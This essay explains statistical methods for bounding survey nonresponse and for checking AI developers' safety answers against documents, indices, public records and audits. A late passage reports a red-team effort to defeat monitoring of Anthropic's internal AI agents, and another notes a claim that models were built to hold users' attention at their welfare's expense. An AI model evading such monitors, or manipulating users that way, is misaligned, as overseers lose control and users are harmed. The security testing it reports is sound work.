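Instead of guessing what the silent companies would have said, a surveyor can work out the lowest and highest results that their answers could have produced. The lowest assumes that none of them has the practice, and the highest assumes that all of them do. With *m* as the share not answering and *A* as the share of respondents with the practice:

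lowest = (1 − *m*) × *A*

highest = (1 − *m*) × *A* + *m*

In an invented example, five of nine companies answer and four of the five report a practice. The share among respondents is 80%, but the true share among all nine could be anywhere from 4/9 (44%) to 8/9 (89%).

The economist Charles Manski helped develop this approach from the late 1980s. In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out that the width of the range always equals the share of the sample that doesn't answer, so a larger sample alone doesn't narrow it.

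Outside information can narrow the range. If reliable public documents show that one company that didn't respond has the practice and another lacks it, the range shrinks to between 5/9 (56%) and 7/9 (78%). The respondents' figure of 80% is then too high for the whole group.

These bounds account for missing answers but assume that the answers given are true. If one of the five original answers might be wrong, and nobody knows which, the range before consulting any documents widens to 3/9 to 9/9.

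### Outside testing in the Summer 2026 answers

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes, Z.ai said no, and the other four companies did not answer. These counts match the invented example, so between 44% and 89% of the nine companies commissioned such tests.

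Public documents don't narrow this range. The institute's researchers found no public mention of outside testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's documentation for its model didn't specify any. But a company can commission a test without publishing anything about it, so the four can't safely be counted as "no", which would reduce the range to a single figure of 44%.

The Future of Life Institute had asked nearly the same question twice before. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) contains the answers from the first round, and its *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) contains those from the second.

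| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Silent | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Silent | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Silent |
| DeepSeek | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not on list | Silent | Silent |
| Mistral | Not on list | Not on list | Silent |
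| Share of respondents saying yes | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Possible share of all companies | 29% to 86% | 63% to 100% | 44% to 89% |

The ranges don't show that outside testing became universal in late 2025 or that it declined afterwards, although both changes appear among respondents alone. All three rounds are compatible with outside testing at all but two of the listed companies, which would be five of seven, then six of eight, then seven of nine.

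Some of the answers are also ambiguous. In Summer 2025, Zhipu ticked "yes" but wrote that it *intended* to share its model with testers, whom it preferred not to name. Treating that answer as unknown would lower the bottom of the range from 2/7 to 1/7. In Winter 2025, xAI ticked "yes" without naming a tester.

Z.ai's reversal is harder to interpret. In Winter 2025 it said that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, had tested GLM-4.6 for general safety issues. The Summer 2026 form still listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's model, although Z.ai had since released GLM-5 and other companies answered about their newer models. Z.ai's two answers contradict each other if both were about GLM-4.6. If the second was about GLM-5, Z.ai may have released that model with less outside scrutiny than GLM-4.6.

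### Margins of error with nine companies

The textbook margin of error for four yeses out of five is about 35 percentage points, which gives a range of 45% to 115%. The upper end is impossible partly because the formula works badly for tiny samples. A better formula would keep the range below 100%, but it would still measure only the error from random sampling, which this survey didn't use. The institute invited all nine companies, and each company decided whether to take part.

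Statisticians have an adjustment for samples that include much of the population, called the finite population correction. It multiplies the margin of error by

√((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of answers. For five companies out of nine, the correction is 0.71, and the margin falls from 35 points to 25. For eight out of nine it is 0.35, and for all nine it is zero. This makes sense, because chance can't affect who is in a sample that includes everyone.

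But the correction assumes that the missing companies are missing at random. With five answers, it gives a range that starts at 55%, even though the true share could be 44%. The false precision gets worse in a larger population. Suppose 500 of a developer's 600 employees answer a survey and 400 of them say yes (invented numbers). The correction shrinks the margin of error around the 80% result from 3.5 points to 1.4. But the true share could be anywhere from 67% to 83%, depending on how the other 100 employees would have answered.

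Dominitz and Manski propose replacing the usual margin with a *total margin of error*, which combines random sampling error with the largest possible error from nonresponse:

total margin = ½ × √((1 − *m*)² ÷ *n* + *m*²)

They apply it to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a sampling margin of error of 2.5 points. If nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, the result becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

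For the question about outside testing, the sampling part is zero because the institute invited every company on its list. That leaves a margin of half of *m*, or 22 points, on either side of 67%, the midpoint of the range. The midpoint is no more likely than other values in the range, but reporting it keeps the largest possible error to 22 points, compared with 36 for reporting the respondents' 80%.

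### Where the conclusion flips

Readers often need to know whether a particular conclusion holds, and for that they may not need an exact percentage. A sensitivity analysis assumes that the silent companies differ from the respondents by a stated amount, then varies the amount until the conclusion changes. With four silent companies there are only five possibilities:

| Silent companies with outside testing | Respondents' share minus silent companies' share | Share of all nine | More than half? | At least three-quarters? |
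|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 80 points | 44% | No | No |
| 1 of 4 | 55 points | 56% | Yes | No |
| 2 of 4 | 30 points | 67% | Yes | No |
| 3 of 4 | 5 points | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 of 4 | −20 points | 89% | Yes | Yes |

The claim that most of these companies commissioned outside tests is false only if none of the four nonrespondents did. The claim that at least three-quarters did is much less certain, because it is false if two of the four did not. The 80% figure among respondents appears to support both claims equally well.

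In a large survey, the surveyor can calculate the tipping point exactly by dividing respondents' lead over the threshold by the share of people who didn't answer. Trump's 54.4% was 4.4 points above half, and 98.6% of voters hadn't responded. His lead among all voters would disappear if support among nonrespondents were about 4.5 points lower than among respondents. Dominitz and Manski consider a gap of up to ten points. Their estimate for Trump then falls to 49.5%, with a total margin of 5.1 points.

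### Choosing a believable range

The value of a sensitivity analysis depends on the range of differences it considers, and a surveyor can easily choose a range that leaves a preferred conclusion unchanged. The surveyor should set the range before seeing the results and explain the reasons for it.

Even a sensible assumption about nonrespondents can rest on data with the same nonresponse problem as the survey. In one example, Dominitz and Manski assume that between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents preferred Trump, which cuts the total margin of error from 49.3 points to 19.7. They base this on a Pew survey in which about two-thirds of voters identified as Democrats or Republicans, in almost equal numbers. But only 4% of the people Pew tried to recruit had taken part, so the survey may not show how nonrespondents vote.

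Companies that stay silent in one round and answer in another offer more direct evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were all silent in Summer 2025, and all three said yes to outside testing when they first answered. Two of those answers covered the same models as the summer form. In Winter 2025 Google DeepMind confirmed outside tests of Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic referred to its documentation for Claude Opus 4. Adding both to the count for Summer 2025, when the list had seven companies, raises the lower limit of that round's range from 2/7 to 4/7 and leaves the upper limit at 6/7. Meta's answer can't be added because it came a year later and concerned a different model.

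These later answers can also test an assumption that would have seemed cautious at the time: that silent companies were no more likely than respondents to commission outside tests. Two of the three respondents in Summer 2025 said yes, so under this assumption at most two of the four silent companies did, for a total of at most 4/7. The later answers show that the total was at least 4/7, so the assumption holds only if neither Meta nor DeepSeek had outside tests.

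There is not enough evidence to conclude that today's silent companies probably commission tests too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already published safety frameworks when they first answered, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still have none. Companies may also wait to answer until they have something good to report. xAI has the most useful record, but it has answered both no and yes, so there is no reason to favour either. For Summer 2026, the full range of zero to four is therefore easier to defend than any narrower one.

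### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A policymaker who wants to know how common outside testing is will get little help from a range of 44% to 89%. The objection is stronger for surveys with low response rates. In the invented survey of 12,000 employees, 300 answered and 215 of those said they could raise concerns safely, so the worst-case range for the whole workforce is 2% to 99%. Nobody could act on that range, and readers may ignore it and use the raw percentage instead.

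Any narrower figure depends on an assumption about the people or companies that didn't answer. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, observes that government agencies usually publish a single number, after using weights or filled-in answers that treat nonresponse as random within groups. That assumption may be right, but the published number doesn't show how much the estimate relies on it. Dominitz and Manski call weighting "useless" when nothing is known about nonrespondents, because it leaves the worst-case range as wide as before.

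Assuming that nothing is known about the missing answers is extreme, because it treats the possibility that all 11,700 silent employees feel unsafe as seriously as any other, and no real workforce is likely to be so uniform. For a staff survey with few answers, a sensitivity analysis with a clearly stated assumption is more useful than worst-case bounds. In a survey of nine companies, the extremes are realistic, since it is quite possible that none of four silent companies commissioned outside tests. In that case, the surveyor should report the bounds first, and then any narrower estimate together with the assumption behind it.

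Each additional company that answers the question about outside testing would narrow the range between the bounds by 11 points, whichever answer it gives. More analysis of the existing five answers would not.

### Naming the companies

With nine companies, a list of who said yes, who said no and who didn't answer takes little more space than a percentage and gives far more information. It shows that all four yeses came from American-owned companies and that the only Chinese respondent said no. It also shows Z.ai's change from yes to no, which can't be separated from other changes in the respondents' average. Readers can apply their own assumptions about xAI or Mistral, or give more weight to the developers whose models they use.

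Naming each company is usually better than reporting a percentage when the population is 20 or fewer, because a single company would then move the result by five points or more. Naming is also better when one careless developer could do serious harm alone, since even a high percentage would then offer little reassurance. The list should keep "no", "declined to answer", "never replied" and "unclear" separate. Percentages become more useful for populations of hundreds, such as all companies that build products on frontier models, because few readers would study every row.

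A surveyor who has promised confidentiality can't publish the list, but can report that between four and eight of nine companies have a practice. Even that may reveal too much in so small a group. If all nine say no, publishing the total discloses every company's answer.

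## Checking answers against documents, tests and inside access

The bounds for companies that didn't respond assume that every answer received is accurate. A surveyor can check those answers by triangulation, which means comparing them with other kinds of evidence. That evidence is most useful when it doesn't come from the company that gave the answer, but developers wrote most of what outsiders can read about their safety practices. Outside scores, public records and accounts from former staff depend less on the company. Auditors can see internal evidence that outsiders can't, but only if the company gives them access.

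### Company documents

If a company says it would halt work on a dangerous model, researchers can check its published safety framework, but the framework may have changed since the company answered the survey. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Of the 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section.

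The companies' explanations of their revisions leave much of this out. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or an announcement, and together they made 392 substantive changes, counting new commitments. Someone who read only the explanations couldn't have identified 252 of these changes (64%). The share falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as identifying a change. Readers couldn't have identified 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated one danger threshold with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

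Developers also replaced nine files without changing the web address or version label, and two of the replacements changed the substance. A surveyor should therefore save a copy of the framework on the day the company answers.

Zhu's percentages are less certain than the wording of the documents, because Claude models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the company had announced the change clearly or vaguely.

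### Scores for safety frameworks

Outside scorers read the same documents, but the company doesn't control their conclusions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did this for SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54%, so the standard was demanding, but most companies could have done much better.

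The scores depend heavily on wording, because "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". This is partly why Meta (21%) scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, which also looked at evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A framework score measures what a developer promises in writing, and its practice can be better or worse than that. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Most of the frameworks mention no executive in charge of risk, but a company could have one without saying so, in which case a survey answer of "yes" and a framework score of zero would both be correct.

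Selection affects these scores too. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, that promised a framework at the Seoul summit and hadn't published one. Scoring each as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. That would be fair here, though not in a survey of practices, because the study measures published commitments and these companies had none.

SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, which belonged to the Emirati company G42 and came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score so that readers could check them.

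Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Of the 86 substantive changes Zhu counted in the replacement, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 26 added a new one, and only four strengthened an existing one. Researchers shouldn't use the 34% to check answers Anthropic gave after the change.

### Promises to the White House

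Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for an indicator if they found evidence for it in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

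| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading developers. Its six members all signed in July 2023, so joining early and belonging to the forum are almost the same thing in this sample. The exception is Inflection, which signed in July but isn't a member. It scored 36.7%, below the September average, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being a leading developer. Sheer size doesn't explain the scores either, since Apple and Nvidia are enormous and scored 13% and 50%. (Apple signed a year after the first group and had only five months to publish evidence.)

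Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling AI-generated sound and images. Companies whose models don't generate either generally received credit for all four, which added 13 percentage points to their scores.

The paper also gives two averages for protecting model weights from theft, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower one fits its other findings. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none, and the other five earned at most two each, so the average can't be more than 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

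Even the 17% doesn't show that security was poor, because the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did it. Some secrecy about security is also sensible.

### The Transparency Index

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers ask companies for evidence and also search for it themselves. For the third edition, they contacted 23 developers and scored 13 on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 41 points.

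Companies disclosed more when asked. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of model weights, whereas Wang and colleagues had found any evidence about weight security for only five of 16. The two lists of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures for the index.

Seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers wrote reports for six others. The company-written reports averaged about 54 points and the researchers' reports about 25. Much of the gap exists because companies can reveal unpublished facts about themselves, but companies that agree to write a report may also be more open in general. To check this, the researchers compared scores on six indicators that depend on public information, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six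 points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports were therefore more open on these indicators too, but by a smaller margin than in the full scores.

Every company also received its draft scores and could respond. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the final average. The responses corrected mistakes, but they also favoured companies whose staff had time to argue their case.

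The researchers' own searches were incomplete. For the six companies that wrote no report, an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources and found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company. It missed information on eight that the researchers had found, and they had to discard some of its results as irrelevant. Even experts who spend weeks looking can therefore overlook published evidence, so failing to find any is weak grounds for marking a company's answer as false.

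The average had been 58 in 2024, but the indicators and the list of companies had also changed since then. More than half of the indicators were new, and only nine were identical. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years lost points, but harder questions may explain part of it.

The index also got responses from a different set of companies than the Future of Life Institute did, so using both sources fills some of the gaps in each. Z.ai, which has answered every one of the institute's questionnaires, didn't respond to the index's invitation. Meta wrote a report for the index in spring 2025 but ignored the institute's questionnaire that summer.

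However, comparing them takes care. In late 2025 Google DeepMind told the institute that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. The index marks Google as not disclosing which outside parties it had contracted to evaluate the model's risks. These results are compatible because the institute asked whether testing took place, while the index covers whether Google disclosed who did it.

The overall scores from the three studies are even harder to compare:

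| Company | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 35 |
| Google | 20% | 77% | 41 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 31 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Declined |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | 14 |
| IBM | Not scored | 53% | 95 |

IBM's overall transparency score is far higher than other developers' partly because it disclosed its training data, energy use and costs. Those disclosures don't show whether IBM tests its models for catastrophic risks. To check a survey answer, a researcher should use the one indicator that matches the question, not the overall score.

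### Public records

Some questions can be settled from records, without relying on the company's word. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that required its nonprofit foundation to appoint, within a year, one more director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, met this condition. The page is hostile to OpenAI, so its agreement is more convincing than a statement from OpenAI would be.

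The record shows that the foundation made the appointment, but not whether the new director can influence safety decisions. Most safety practices leave no such record at all. Some of the reports that new laws require go only to regulators, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

### How many people work on safety

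Outsiders can also collect their own data, and one such attempt led to an open disagreement in March 2026. A Bloomberg columnist asked four developers how many safety staff they employed. When they declined to say, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The column, carried by Mint, reports that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

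OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, but none gave a figure of its own. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing AI risks.

Both sides could be counting honestly, because "safety staff" has no agreed definition. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees (all the numbers here are invented):

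| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Members of teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their name | 60 | 3% |
| The above, plus security staff and people who handle misuse | 160 | 8% |
| All of the above, plus engineers elsewhere who spend at least half their time reducing risks | 300 | 15% |

An outsider who reads job titles would report 3%, and a company spokesperson could truthfully say 15%.

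Glass.ai tried to count generously, so it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who may be outsiders paid for reporting flaws. Its count could therefore be too high in some places, but it must also have missed employees whose profiles include little about their work.

The total number of employees is just as uncertain. The LinkedIn headcounts that thezvi quoted four months later add up to about 26,000 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone. Hiring can hardly explain a jump from 11,000, so the two counts probably included different people. Dividing 373 by the larger total gives 1.4%.

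Safety staff would be a small share of employees even if the count of 373 is much too low. If Glass.ai found only one in three of them, the true share would still be only about 10% of 11,000 employees. The companies' objections are a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but they include no numbers, so they don't support any particular alternative. A questionnaire could get a better count by asking how many employees, on a given date, were spending at least half their time on a stated list of tasks, with contractors counted separately. It should ask for the total number of employees on the same basis.

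### Accounts from insiders

Former employees can report things that a company would leave out of a questionnaire. The same column mentions Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He resigned in February 2026, writing of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that OpenAI was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare.

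Such accounts help check survey answers only when they describe a specific practice. Sharma's statement may be true, but it doesn't contradict any particular answer Anthropic gave. According to the column, former staff had also rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. A surveyor could follow up by asking each developer to list, with dates, the releases it delayed for safety reasons.

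One well-documented account can disprove a claim that a company always does something. If a developer says it finishes testing before every release, a single email showing that it once didn't is enough. But even ten such emails wouldn't show how often this happens.

### When sources share an origin

Whether a claim deserves more trust when another source repeats it depends on where the sources got their information.

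In an invented example, 100 of 200 companies have a practice. When asked about it, 90% of the companies that have it say yes, and so do 40% of those that don't. Of the 130 companies that say yes, 90 have the practice, so a company that says yes has a 69% chance of having it.

If a second source is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will report the practice at 81 of the 90 companies that have it and 16 of the 40 that don't. When both sources report the practice, the chance that the company has it is 81 out of 97, or 84%.

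If the additional source always copies the company's answer, it gives a yes for all 130 companies, and the chance stays at 69%. If it copies the answer half the time and reflects an independent check the other half, the chance rises only to about 75%.

Sources on AI developers often copy from one another. A company may paste a sentence from its framework into a questionnaire, an outside scorer may give it credit for the same sentence, and a newspaper may then report the score. The three sources agree, but they all rely on one statement by the company. Separate studies can also share researchers. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, so similar judgements in the two studies aren't fully independent.

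Bad scores can also share a cause. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had one of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, in which no company scored above a C+. DeepSeek also scored below average for transparency and had no framework for SaferAI to assess. All three results partly reflect how little DeepSeek publishes, so they are not three separate signs of poor safety.

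Before counting a source as confirmation, a researcher should trace the claim back to whoever first observed the practice. A testing organisation that confirms it tested a model adds evidence because it knows this from its own work, whereas a report that cites the developer's announcement of the test only repeats the developer's claim.

### Audits with inside access

An auditor can look behind the announcement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims. The experts would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

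| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers particular systems | Recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
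| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and wider checks of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at the lowest level is therefore only partly independent of the company's own answers. In the invented example above, it would be closer to the source that copies half the time than to the fully independent one. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from more demand for assessments. That is a reason to examine their recommendations closely, but it doesn't make the weaknesses they describe in current practice less real.

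Inside access can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If a survey had asked whether Anthropic monitored its internal agents, the company could have truthfully answered "yes", and readers would not have learned about these weaknesses.

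Auditors could also estimate how many survey answers are false without checking them all. Suppose a company answers 34 questions, and an auditor then picks ten at random to check against internal evidence. If two prove false, the best estimate is that about seven of the 34 are false. With only ten checks, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 17, but even that is more than outsiders know now. The auditor has to choose the questions after the company has answered, or the company could take extra care over those ten.

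The findings don't stay valid for long. A company can change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools without changing the model itself, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. An audit from March may therefore be little help in checking an answer given in September. The audit may also cover only a company's best-protected product and leave out a riskier system that staff use internally.

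Audits also have the same selection problem as surveys, because companies currently decide whether to take part and can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of its Opus 4.6 staff survey, although it didn't.

Letting companies veto audit reports can distort the published record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 12 of 20 audits are favourable. If companies allow publication of all 12 favourable reports and half of the other eight, 12 of the 16 published reports (75%) are favourable, when the true share is 60%. To prevent this, the auditor and the company should agree before the work starts that the auditor will publish the audit's scope, assurance level and main conclusions, with cuts only for sensitive details. A public list of all audits begun would show which reports were never published.

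Audit reports cover only companies that agree to be audited, so even if every report were published, the results would need the same kind of bounds as survey answers.
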